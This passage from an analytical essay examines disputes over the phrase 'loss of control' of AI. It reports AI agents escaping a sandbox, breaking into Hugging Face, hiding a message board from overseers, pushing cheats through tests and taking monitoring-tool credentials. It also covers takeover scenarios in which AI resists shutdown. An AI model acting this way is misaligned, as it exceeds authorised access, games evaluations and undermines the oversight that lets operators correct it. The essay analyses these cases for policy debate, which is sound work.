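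Another possible example of this switch comes closer to using the phrase "loss of control". The Center for Humane Technology's *Why Loss of Control Is Not Science Fiction* summarises a podcast with Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who co-founded the AI security firm Gladstone AI. According to the summary, they describe a situation in which "AI uncontrollability is already here". Yet Gladstone's Action Plan reserves "loss of control" for a system that defeats every attempt at containment, which no known system has done. If "uncontrollability" means something milder, its arrival does not show that loss of control in Gladstone's sense is more than science fiction.

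In the Harrises' defence, the wording comes from the Center's summary, and "uncontrollability" might describe a property of AI systems rather than an event. Someone can believe that nobody knows how to control today's systems reliably without believing that any of them has escaped.

Some people who worry about loss of control specify which sense they mean. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) counts three of the summer's incidents as loss of control, but places them at Level 2 of the institute's scale. In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, the AI scientist Joshua Joseph uses "loss of (collective) control" to mean a future in which independent agents answer to nobody.

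### Critics who come close to making the charge

No prominent critic seems to have made the full charge about the phrase "loss of control" itself. Most of the criticism concerns particular policies or other words, especially "rogue".

The Indian Express comes closest to making this charge. It observes that people first discussed the agents' behaviour as getting around safeguards, and later cited the same kind of behaviour as evidence that more capable AI may become difficult to control. It asks how the discussion went from rule-breaking to "loss of control", and answers that evidence about current systems has become mixed up with assumptions about future ones. That is a weaker charge than saying that advocates switch between meanings.

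The article also reports the views of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who have long doubted that capable AI would necessarily escape human control. They now concede that companies have implemented basic controls less well than they expected. But they do not take the incidents as evidence that humans are losing control, because the agents were still trying to complete their assigned tasks and people could intervene. This conclusion depends partly on the definition, since someone using the EU Code's definition might accept everything they say about the agents and still call the breach a loss of control.

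*How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about military AI in Eurasia Review, points out that "loss of control" can mean an incorrect recommendation, an unauthorised action, a failed intervention or a system that nobody can bring back under control. It says that an honest public debate depends on distinguishing these meanings, but it does not accuse anyone of failing to do so.

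Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist at York University, accuses AI companies, rather than advocates, of switching. She told The Indian Express that companies present their systems as autonomous and hard to control when the harm is spectacular, and as mere tools that somebody misused when the harm is mundane. In her view, both descriptions shift responsibility away from the company. This is a switch between two descriptions of AI, not between two senses of "loss of control". Her accusation would be stronger with an example of one company doing both.

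### Dean Ball's objection to the Superintelligence Statement

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, has made a similar complaint about a proposed ban on developing superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, called for the ban in its short Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed "safely and controllably". Tens of thousands of people signed the statement, including Bengio and Russell.

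Ball replied that the statement was a prelude to giving global institutions a monopoly over the technology. He wrote that there was no consensus about that, so it was counterproductive to create a "false appearance of consensus" for a policy he considered radical and dangerous.

This resembles the last step of the charge, because Ball thinks agreement to one thing will serve as support for another. But the two things are a goal and the means of achieving it, not two meanings of a word. The statement also does not rely on contained incidents, and its central demand is already bold.

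In Shapira's podcast debate *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Ball explained why he expects the goal to lead to a monopoly. He argued that somebody has to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it is safe. Under a ban, only a specially approved group, perhaps a global cartel of governments, could do that, and it would then have a monopoly. If Ball is right, some people have signed a statement whose consequences they would reject. That would be a serious problem with the statement, but it would come from not thinking the policy through and need not involve deception.

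Tegmark replied that the law would not have to define superintelligence. He said governments could treat AI as they treat medicines and require companies to show independent experts that the harms are acceptably small. A company with a very powerful system would have to show that it could keep the system under control. Ball remarked that Tegmark was now proposing a licensing regime instead of a ban. Tegmark agreed and said other technologies had inspired the idea.

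Tegmark's support for licensing is consistent with the prohibition in the statement, although licensing sounds milder and might look like a retreat from the bailey to the motte. The statement always allowed the prohibition to end once certain conditions were met, and a regulator that refuses a licence to any company that cannot demonstrate control would in effect prohibit that company's system. Tegmark would be using a motte and bailey if he won support for licensing and then presented it as support for an unconditional ban.

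Ball objects despite thinking superintelligence is likely. In an interview with Wiblin, he put the chance of general superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%. He worries less about rogue AI than about an erosion of human control, which sounds more like passive than active loss of control. He and Tegmark disagree largely about which policies would make things worse.

### Arnold's partial defence

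Raymond Arnold, who wrote *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse*, calls concerns like Ball's "totally reasonable", even though he believes the world is in peril and wants a large shift in what is politically possible. When he began the post, he had a different example in mind, the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Someone who accepts the book's main claim might worry about being recruited to Yudkowsky's whole way of thinking about the problem. They might also worry that others will use their agreement to build a giant regulatory apparatus that stifles progress without solving the problem.

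In this example, the motte is the claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. This is the most extreme form of the narrow sense. The book's argument may have other faults, but its title mentions extinction, so readers know this is the claim before they are asked to agree about smaller incidents.

Arnold makes a similar point about policy. He thinks MIRI has fairly consistently told people its bold position, including that governments should be willing to go to war over illegal data centres. A speaker using a motte and bailey drops the bold claim when challenged, whereas MIRI repeats it. But this defends only MIRI, and Arnold says that other groups have not always been so clear and that even MIRI's people are careful only "on a good day".

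He is more worried about hedge drift, especially once people without a settled position join in on social media. An opponent who hears all these speakers may feel that a single movement keeps changing its story. But if each speaker means the same thing throughout, nobody has switched meanings.

Arnold admits he has no specific solution. He wants people who seek agreement on simple statements to acknowledge the danger and make some effort to counter it. He wants people who agree with a statement but fear where it will lead to cut the first group some slack, though "not infinite slack". He also has his own reason to oppose switching, since he thinks avoiding disaster will require dozens of political and business leaders to understand the problem clearly, and agreement won by confusing people would not produce that understanding.

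### The separate charge of exaggeration

People often combine the charge of switching senses with accusations of exaggeration and self-interest, but the three need different evidence. A critic can show switching only by finding the same speaker relying on two meanings of a term. A critic can show exaggeration by comparing a single claim with the facts. Showing self-interest requires identifying what the speaker stands to gain, and the speaker's claim may still be accurate.

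In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, the journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) mainly accuses people of exaggerating because they are willing to repeat "AI company ad copy". He cites the policy advocate Peter Wildeford, who saw evidence of "a whole emergent AI society", and the congressman Ted Lieu, who said that the agents had chosen a leader and included "kamikaze agents". Higgins comes close to the charge of switching meanings when he writes that people treated the breach as something that could end the debate with skeptics about the danger of AI.

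Higgins has a good point about the evidence. The outside investigators did not assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, so their report cannot settle whether the agents escaped because they were very capable or because the sandbox was poor. The two explanations have different implications for how hard future systems will be to contain. But Higgins goes too far when he suggests that the agents were "not properly restricted" rather than "cheating" or "hacking", because breaking out of a poorly secured sandbox is still hacking. He also says that the agents communicated as they had been instructed to, but according to OpenAI they improvised a message board that the company did not know about.

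One of his examples does involve a change of meaning. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, asked CBS News what to expect from much more powerful models if a model this capable "cannot be contained". OpenAI's sandbox had failed to contain the agents, but OpenAI contained them once it understood what was happening. Hobbhahn's wording presents the failure of one set of barriers as a general inability to contain the model, although researchers at Apollo have warned about raising false alarms. His question would sound less alarming with "was not contained at first", but it would still be worth asking.

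In October, a column by Desai, a scholar of technology law and ethics, criticised headlines about AI agents going rogue. In the version published by Homeland Security News Wire, *The 'War Games' Problem*, Desai objects that such headlines attribute a human trait to software and give the impression that the agents were beyond their makers' control and that the companies could do little about it. This is close to the charge of switching, since readers learn that agents exceeded their limits and come away believing that nobody could have stopped them. But Desai is criticising journalists, wants readers to hold companies responsible, and does not discuss takeover.

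The column takes its name from the 1983 film *War Games*, in which a military computer that can launch nuclear missiles treats global thermonuclear war as a game. Desai argues that software with a fixed objective will pursue every option its makers have not ruled out, and that computer scientists have known this for decades. The argument only partly fits the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI had ruled out access to the public internet and built a sandbox to prevent it, but the agents still got out. Desai could reply that OpenAI should have built a better sandbox, since the problem had been known for decades.

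Someone can object to the word "rogue" and still think the incidents were important. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits clickbait headlines and obscures important issues, and the rest of its headline says that increasingly concerned researchers want a slowdown.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for exaggeration in academic work. They searched two databases for papers on existential risk from AI and narrowed the 233 results to 81 peer-reviewed papers. They describe a literature full of "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims" and a "rhetorical escalation" that relies on apocalyptic language. Many of the papers associated out-of-control AI with mental states such as consciousness or self-awareness.

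This result is partly due to the method. The search terms included "human extinction" and "rogue AI", so papers with dramatic language were bound to be common. The search also dates from September 2024, before the incidents of 2025 and 2026, so the review cannot show whether anyone uses contained incidents to support claims about takeover. It does show that this inference would fail for some of the papers, because an agent that exceeds its permissions is not evidence that AI will escape control by becoming self-aware.

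### The separate charge of self-interest

Other critics ask who benefits from talk of catastrophe. Kayser-Bril (2026), who writes for AlgorithmWatch, argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI companies have reversed the tobacco industry's strategy. When scientists found that smoking was harmful, cigarette companies asked for more research, whereas AI executives draw attention to dangers that have not happened yet. Kayser-Bril thinks this makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the companies can handle what they have built.

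Kayser-Bril's main example is the open letter of March 2023, in which Elon Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models and warned that we might lose "control of our civilization". None of the executives who signed it kept to the moratorium. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction and praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Some months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. He thinks it more likely that the executives noticed how well the story worked than that they had a secret plan.

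The sequence of events is suggestive, but ChatGPT had become a global sensation shortly before the letter, which alone could explain much of the new interest in future AI. The people warning of catastrophe were also not all executives. Bareis and colleagues, who are critical of the idea, note that well-established scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio were among the notable signers of the 2023 letters. Even if Kayser-Bril is right about the executives' motives, the letter is not an example of switching senses, because losing control of civilisation is plainly the narrow sense and could not be confused with an AI deleting a few files.

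Critics also disagree about how the fear helps companies. Kayser-Bril thinks it helps them avoid binding rules. Talking Points Memo's *Trying to Make Sense of the AI Experts* suggests that it could help them obtain a pause, which would maintain the leading companies' advantage and let them cut back on expensive research as they prepare to go public. The Hindustan Times editorial *Companies need to prove their safety measures work* likewise says that Amodei's proposals play on people's fears and would preserve the dominance of a handful of firms. Different companies could benefit in different ways, but if both light and strict regulation count as proof that fear serves the industry, it is hard to see what would count against the theory.

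Talking Points Memo warns against dismissing the safety concerns on these grounds, and the Hindustan Times editorial itself calls rogue AI a serious risk. A company with a stake in a claim can still be right, but its self-interest matters more when nobody else can check the claim, as when it describes the behaviour of a model that outsiders cannot use. The editorial points out that even an independent auditor sees only what the company allows, and that OpenAI's outside investigators could not query the model involved in the breach.

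## The charge that skeptics attack only the narrowest meaning

Advocates of precaution complain in turn that skeptics take "loss of control" to mean a machine that hates people or wipes them out, argue that this won't happen, and conclude that loss of control is not much to worry about.

The charge is strongest when the people making it concede everything the skeptic says about the machine. Even if no AI system has ever felt anything about anyone, and none could exterminate humanity if it tried, an agent could still break into a hospital's computers while doing a job that somebody gave it. None of the eight official definitions compared earlier requires malice or consciousness. Only the Shanghai statement mentions existential risk, and RAND's is the only other definition that always requires a potential catastrophe. The skeptic has therefore refuted a view that some people do hold and treated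 the other views as refuted too, which makes the argument a weak man rather than a straw man.

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complains that many educated people dismiss AI safety concerns almost entirely, even though the models are improving rapidly. One of its examples is a Bluesky user who called the Hugging Face attack a marketing pitch. Platformer answers that OpenAI failed to notice the attack for several days and that law enforcement got involved. Someone who thinks the attack was a stunt is wrong about what happened, but that is a different mistake from attacking only the narrowest meaning of "loss of control." Writers who take the technology seriously and argue about what it could do are better test cases for the charge.

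### Checkpoints on the way to extinction

The best-known argument of this sort appeared in July 2023, three years before the breach. *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues in the magazine Noema, responded to a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. The four AI researchers think extinction by a rogue superintelligence is possible but extremely unlikely.

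They grant for the sake of argument that someone could build a superintelligence, and then ask how one species drives another extinct. Superior intelligence is not what matters, they argue. When plants diversified in the Late Devonian period, they changed the atmosphere and probably helped to kill three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably brighter than a plant. Richards and colleagues find three ways in which one species can finish off another, and argue that AI can't currently do any of them:

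- **Competing for resources.** AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and networks. People would become superfluous only if machines ran everything from mining and shipping to chip factories, and robotics is advancing much more slowly than software.
- **Hunting.** AI could kill people on a large scale if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but governments would first have to build autonomous weapons of that kind.
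- **Changing the environment.** People decide how many data centres and power stations to build.

Each of these developments would take a long time and give people a chance to see the danger and stop it. Richards and colleagues call these chances checkpoints and infer that humanity would know in advance if extinction were becoming a credible threat.

They also argue that governments have limited attention and pass only so many laws a year, so a campaign against extinction could distract them from surveillance, disinformation and the effects of AI on workers. They compare the case for prioritising extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If an outcome is infinitely bad, any probability above zero is enough for it to outweigh everything else.

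Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, restate the checkpoints argument formally. They are reconstructing a line of thought that several people have expressed, and don't claim that Richards and colleagues would endorse every step:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
2. These include decisions about whether to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction and shut it down if it becomes a threat.
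3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
4. Therefore, people have the ability to prevent the catastrophe by making appropriate decisions.

The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because being able to prevent something doesn't make it unlikely. People could prevent most house fires, but many still happen. To show that extinction is a remote prospect, the argument also needs a reason to expect that people would recognise the checkpoints and act on them.

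Swoboda and colleagues doubt that they would. They think the checkpoints that come after someone has built a superintelligence are nearly useless. By the usual definition, such a system greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains, including planning and persuasion. It could make money on financial markets, hack into weapons facilities without waiting for anyone to grant it access, and store copies of itself in many places so that nobody could switch it off. They find the earlier decision about whether to build it more promising. But developers would have to recognise that they were about to create something dangerous, and all of them would have to hold back. Models have surprised their developers with new abilities before. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined. (One of the paper's authors works at the institute.)

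The part about later checkpoints is persuasive largely because of how superintelligence is defined, since a system that is better than humans at virtually everything will outwit them almost by definition. Richards and colleagues were pointing to a physical obstacle, since breaking into a bank's computers does not produce a chip factory. They acknowledge that a superintelligence could pay people to build one or trick them into it. They propose teaching people about AI manipulation and developing software against it, as people already do against phishing, but this seems weak if the manipulator is more persuasive than any human. Still, a chip factory takes years and many workers to build, so somebody might notice what it was for. The part about the earlier decision is more convincing because it relies on how companies have behaved.

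The Hugging Face breach is a small test of whether people use their opportunities to intervene. OpenAI's staff had one when they looked into the alert in late June, and they didn't use it. The test is small because staff at a busy company can easily misjudge a single alert, whereas nobody could overlook the automation of the world's mines and ports.

Swoboda and colleagues also examine the worry that talk of extinction distracts from AI ethics, and find little evidence for it. Interest in AI ethics stayed steady or grew while talk of extinction increased. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there could be some trade-offs.

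The charge mostly does not apply to the Noema essay. It disputes the claim the Center for AI Safety actually made, and concludes only that extinction by superintelligent AI should not be a global priority. It grants that AI could accidentally kill many people, potentially millions, for example through unexpected behaviour in a nuclear strike system, and says that a flawed and not very intelligent system is more likely to do this than a superintelligence. It also supports work on detecting manipulative behaviour that no engineer intended. These concerns can easily include a contained incident.

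The essay overlooks that people could survive and still lose control permanently. Richards and colleagues expect a superintelligence to preserve humanity because it would need people, much as people need the plants that produce oxygen. But plants have no control over the people who preserve them. An AI system that relied on human workers would have a reason to keep them alive, and perhaps also to prevent them from interfering. The argument from dependence does not rule out this outcome, which would be loss of control in the narrow sense without extinction.

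Skeptics can fairly reply that their opponents chose the narrow meaning. Swoboda and colleagues note that philosophers such as Toby Ord also count a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia as existential risks, but propose to understand the term primarily as extinction because the debate is mostly about that. If even scholars who defend the concern define it this way, a critic who refutes the claim about extinction has not picked an unusually weak version of the concern.

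### Agents that were only solving their task

The incidents of 2026 produced a different rebuttal, about motives. Tom's Guide's *AI gone wild* explains that a "rogue" agent has not become conscious. It compares the agent to a navigation app that is told to reach the airport as fast as possible and might choose a route straight through a playground. In The New Indian Express, K Ramarao Kanneganti, chief technology officer of Aganitha AI, imagines an agent that has permission to clean a house but finds the front door locked. He says that an older system might give up, while a more capable one might look for a spare key or another way in, and that there is no need to imagine evil intentions.

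These writers were refuting claims that people had actually made. Newport's *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue* collects some of the first reactions to the breach, including an Associated Press story that joked that James Cameron, the director of *The Terminator*, "did warn us". Ann Dooms, a professor at the Belgian university VUB, blames OpenAI for encouraging this way of talking, because its own reports treated the models as the main actors.

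The explanation refutes the idea that the agents were hostile or had woken up. That doesn't by itself make a takeover less likely, because the usual argument for takeover doesn't involve hostility either. As Swoboda and colleagues summarise it, that argument starts from the difficulty of telling a machine exactly what people want, a problem illustrated by King Midas, whose food turned to gold. The second premise is that almost any goal gives a system reasons to keep itself running and acquire resources. In the standard thought experiment, an AI that takes over the world to make paperclips is also only solving its task.

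So saying that the agents had no malice hardly changes the argument about loss of control in the narrow sense, and it concedes loss of control in the broad sense. If the agents broke into another company because that helped with a test, they acted outside what their operators had authorised. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* similarly describes an agent pursuing its objective too far, and takes this as a sign of how hard powerful systems are to contain. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist quoted in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, says that models will pursue a goal by any available means unless explicitly trained not to, and that competition gives companies little incentive to impose safety controls on their own. If he is right, the agents' lack of malice is no reason to expect fewer incidents.

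It is also doubtful that the agents were solving their task, because outside investigators found evidence that the agents were trying to get their cheats accepted. The New Indian Express' *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* finds both the story that the agents went rogue and the story that they only did what they were rewarded for limited.

A skeptic could make a better argument from the same facts. Agents whose only goal is to pass a test have no obvious reason to continue once it ends, so their ambitions are limited even if they would use any means to pass. This counts against reading the breach as a failed takeover, but it is less reassuring about the damage they might do during the test.

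Tom's Guide comes closest to making the error, in a passage headed "Why you can sleep easy". It says that such incidents usually happen inside purpose-built sandboxes, and that the AI tools people normally use are protected by human approval for high-stakes actions, strict limits on what the system can reach, and shutoff switches. But the Hugging Face breach was alarming because the agents got out of the sandbox, which means a strict limit on what they could reach had failed. In fairness, the article is reassuring readers about products they might use at home, whereas OpenAI was testing an unreleased model with some safeguards switched off. Nor does the article treat the matter as trivial, since it explains sympathetically why AI companies want governments to coordinate a slowdown.

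A New Indian Express article rejects the idea of malicious AI without dismissing the problem. Karthik Vaidhyanathan, a software engineering researcher, told the paper that an agent instructed to cut a company's computing costs might shut down systems the company needs. He says there is "definitely a safety problem" unless people start to limit what agents can do on their own. The article adds that the incidents show why permissions and safeguards matter, but not that humanity is inevitably heading for extinction. The "War Games" column published by Homeland Security News Wire doesn't dismiss the problem either. It rejects the word "rogue" in order to hold companies responsible.

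### Harm that stops short of extinction

An argument confined to malice and extinction can miss serious harm from which people recover. According to an essay on India's plans in The New Indian Express, Hugging Face had to rebuild roughly a third of its infrastructure. Some days after the attack, agents also gained administrator access to one of the AI lab's own research clusters, along with the credentials for the security tool meant to monitor it. Both companies are still in business, but a similar intrusion into a hospital network or a power grid might kill some of the people who depend on it, even if it also ended within a week.

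Such an argument can also miss a slow, undramatic handover of control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human workers, citizens and participants. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions would have less reason to take account of them, and people would have less power to insist, even if no AI system ever tried to seize control. The Center for Humane Technology similarly considers Terminator-style rebellions among the least likely scenarios, and worries more about a "soft surrender" of decisions that becomes irreversible before anyone notices. This challenges the Noema essay's reassurance that the road to a fully automated economy is long and that each major step gives people a chance to intervene. If every step is profitable and looks harmless on its own, it's unclear who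 would intervene, or at which step.

### The skeptics' replies

Skeptics can defend their choice of target by pointing to policy. If somebody proposes to ban a technology because it could end humanity, the obvious question is whether it could. Refuting a milder claim or admitting that AI agents sometimes delete files would not answer the proposal.

Narayanan and Kapoor develop a version of this reply in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which they wrote before the July breach. They call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts activity because of harms that have not yet occurred, burdens people not directly responsible for them, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. They recall that the American government once restricted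 exports of encryption software on the grounds that it would help criminals. Courts and officials later reversed the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

The essay calls for governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, instead of restricting AI models. For example, governments could help schools, hospitals and power grids find their security flaws, and improve the screening of orders for synthetic biology materials. The essay is mainly about people who misuse AI, and one of its main objections to restrictions is that adversaries can match the most advanced models within months. That objection is weaker against rules for a company whose own agents might escape. Resilience would help in both cases, because a hospital with better security is harder to hack whether or not a human sent the agent.

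The reply applies only to demanding policies. It gives no reason to oppose incident reports or outside audits, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say both sides agree on transparency and auditing. A skeptic who opposes a modest reporting rule because extinction is improbable can't use this defence.

Another reply is that the broad sense describes ordinary problems of safety engineering. Machines have always done things their operators did not want, and engineers have responded with better barriers and alarms. On this view, skeptics acknowledge contained incidents but see no need for a frightening name or a new field.

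This is partly right, but the word "ordinary" can obscure how much work remains. Swoboda and colleagues make a similar point about what they call the argument from human frailty, which holds that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings such as carelessness, so reducing those failings would make studying takeover largely unnecessary. They agree that this approach could reduce many serious risks. But if every accident counts as a human failing, the advice becomes trivially true and gives no practical guidance. Likewise, the July breach may have been an engineering failure, but someone still has to work out how to build a sandbox that can contain more capable agents.

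### Narayanan and Kapoor on control

The charge fits Narayanan and Kapoor badly, although they are probably the best-known skeptics of AI takeover. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will transform society about as gradually as electricity did, and that people can remain in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

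Much of the essay is about problems of control less extreme than an AI takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable. They argue that greater capabilities could give AI systems more power, which could then lead to a loss of control. People who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can stop AI systems from gaining that much power, so they try to give powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep the systems from gaining that power.

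To do this, Narayanan and Kapoor look for methods between trusting the model's own judgement about safety and having a person approve every action. They expect the latter to end in rubber-stamping or in defeat by less careful competitors. Companies can instead audit systems before release, monitor them in use, install circuit breakers that halt them when they cross a limit, make their actions reversible, and give each system access only to what its task requires. They also discuss how this could fail. For instance, if one company's agent ran almost every consumer device, its misbehaviour could destroy data on a catastrophic scale. They leave out military AI, which is a large omission, though they say so explicitly.

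Narayanan and Kapoor also address the narrow sense. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think research could similarly show whether the assumptions behind AI takeover are true. After criticising the paperclip story, they consider a more sophisticated worry, that a system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. They call this "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. An advocate may find that answer too quick, but Narayanan and Kapoor have not chosen only the weakest argument.

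Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about ordinary control were less accurate. In their 2025 essay, they imagine a robot that is told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible and tries to steal them. They write that such behaviour "would lead to immediate shutdown and redesign". But OpenAI continued testing for weeks after it first noticed agents misbehaving. Narayanan and Kapoor were explaining how a system comes to be trusted with consequential decisions, and OpenAI never meant to release the model responsible for most of the breach, but unreleased agents can still break into another company.

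In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular areas such as cybersecurity. They had considered loss of control in the broad sense, and these mistakes came from being too optimistic about it, not from thinking only about extinction.

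Kapoor and Narayanan's title applies the phrase "loss-of-control" to the incidents, but The Indian Express reports that they do not see the incidents as evidence that humans are losing control. These positions are consistent, because operators can lose control of particular agents while people in general keep control of the technology. Kapoor and Narayanan think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. They want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do, and they want additional money to go toward controlling agents rather than aligning them. They also reject the assumption that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic, and would rather identify specific dangers and defend against each one, starting with cyberattacks.

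Kapoor and Narayanan have also qualified the reply that all this is ordinary engineering. They now say that controlling AI agents takes more than applying 30-year-old security methods, and that keeping up with more capable agents will require new research. This moves them some way towards the position of *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a LessWrong essay that had called the idea that AI can be controlled without technical breakthroughs "deeply wrong". They remain cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace.

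They are optimistic partly because of how the incidents came to light. They argue that the agents' behaviour became widely known while the agents were still bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm, which they say is to be expected if AI develops gradually. But the public record is a biased sample, because it would not include agents that hid their traces well. Even in this case, Hugging Face caught the intruders before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

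## The view that small and large failures of control are one continuum

Some people who worry about AI think "loss of control" is the right term for both small and large failures, because the same mechanism, a system pursuing a goal that its operators did not intend and cannot correct, could produce either a deleted inbox or a takeover. On this view, using one phrase for both is no more misleading than using "fire" for a burning saucepan and a burning city. Someone who moves from the small case to the large one is then making a claim about causes, and has not necessarily switched meanings. By contrast, critics who accuse advocates of switching meanings, and advocates who accuse skeptics of attacking only the narrowest meaning, both treat the broad and narrow senses as separate.

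Stuart Russell is the best-known advocate of something like this view. In February 2026 he told a meeting in New Delhi that the problem comes from "a combination of misalignment and competence", according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit*. In ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer*, an interview in Estonian, he says misalignment arises because agents are usually built to maximise a single measure of performance, which can never include everything that matters. A more competent agent will pursue the flawed measure more effectively.

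Russell discussed both ends of the range at the Hindustan Times Leadership Summit in November 2026. Hindustan Times reports that he explained the Hugging Face breach by saying that OpenAI asked its agents to do well on a cyber exam, so they went to steal information from another company. Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive* reports a far worse scenario that he described at the same event. AI systems shut down American air traffic control for several weeks, and when the public loses patience and tries to take them offline, the systems take over the internet to prevent it. People could still shut the internet down, but that would cost tens of trillions of dollars, and thousands or even millions might die as supply chains collapsed.

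Russell presented this as a typical scenario that people think about, not as a forecast. It starts as a serious but recoverable accident and becomes much worse when people try to correct it and find they would have to give up too much. The systems don't need to acquire a new goal for this to happen.

But the mechanism fits some contained incidents badly. Hindustan Times lists four that Anthropic disclosed between July and September, all from evaluations in which the company had mistakenly connected models to the internet. In one, Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. The model was apparently pursuing its assigned goal against the wrong business. In another, an internal research model compromised unrelated accounts and then backed off. Careless test design may explain these cases better than misaligned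 goals do.

The words "cannot correct" do not strictly fit a contained incident, because people do correct the system, only later than they should have. The small and large cases can share an unintended goal, but they differ in whether correction takes an hour, takes a week or never happens.

### Control as the ability to set and get goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control broadly enough to cover the whole range of failures, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world or a set of such states. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, and a lottery winner did not control winning, because nobody can win reliably without cheating.

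The paper says that being in control has four requirements:

- **Goal-setting.** A person or group must be able to choose goals and replace them when circumstances change.
- **A control loop.** They need some way to sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene.
- **Requisite variety.** This term from cybernetics, the study of control and communication, means having enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbances come up.
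- **Alignment.** The goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole closely enough.

In the July breach, OpenAI could still set goals, but its control loop failed repeatedly. Staff misjudged an alert, left new routes open and did not know for days that the agents were out again. The agents' goals had also diverged from OpenAI's.

Under this definition, control is "not a binary state" and depends on who is supposed to have it and at what level. A truck driver who skids on a wet road may recover and arrive safely. If the truck crashes, the driver may die, but the delivery company can send another truck. If an earthquake stops most of its drivers, the company itself can no longer deliver on time. Similarly, OpenAI lost control of a test without losing control of the company.

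The paper's example of the *Titanic* supports the continuum view but also complicates it. With four ruptured compartments, the ship could have stayed afloat and probably reached New York, but the iceberg ruptured five and the ship sank. Although damage increased by degrees, one more compartment determined whether the ship sank. Even then, the passengers could probably have reached New York with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation. A sailor who had seen several small leaks would have understood how ships sink without knowing how likely the next collision was to sink one.

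The definition gives a good reason to use one term, but it isn't Russell's reason. Many of the failures it covers involve no unintended goal. For instance, the payments company Klarna replaced much of its customer-service workforce with an AI assistant, found that service got worse, especially in unusual cases, and had to commit to rehiring people. In the paper's terms, Klarna lacked requisite variety. The paper says that the potential for loss of control, as it defines it, has long existed. A concept this broad can describe both a bad staffing decision and the end of human self-government, but we can't infer much about the second from the first.

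### Accidents as failures of a control structure

Safety engineers have a narrower way to connect small and large failures. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a method that engineers have used in safety-critical industries for decades. The method models an organisation and its machines as a control structure. A controller, which may be a person or a computer, sends instructions to a process through actuators and receives feedback through sensors. The controller must keep the system within limits called safety constraints, and it has lost control if the system ends up outside them.

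Barrett and colleagues point out that an AI system might operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard because the controls around it were inadequate. To find such hazards, an analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws the control structure, identifies instructions that would be unsafe, and works out how someone or something might come to give them. The losses can range from an ordinary accident to human extinction. In their example, a national intelligence agency uses AI agents to monitor chats.

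On this view, a contained incident is useful mainly because it reveals a fault in the structure. The decision not to stop OpenAI's test in June would deserve investigation even if no agent had reached Hugging Face. Barrett and colleagues also discuss how gradual degradation can eventually lead to a loss of control, which is close to what the continuum view requires.

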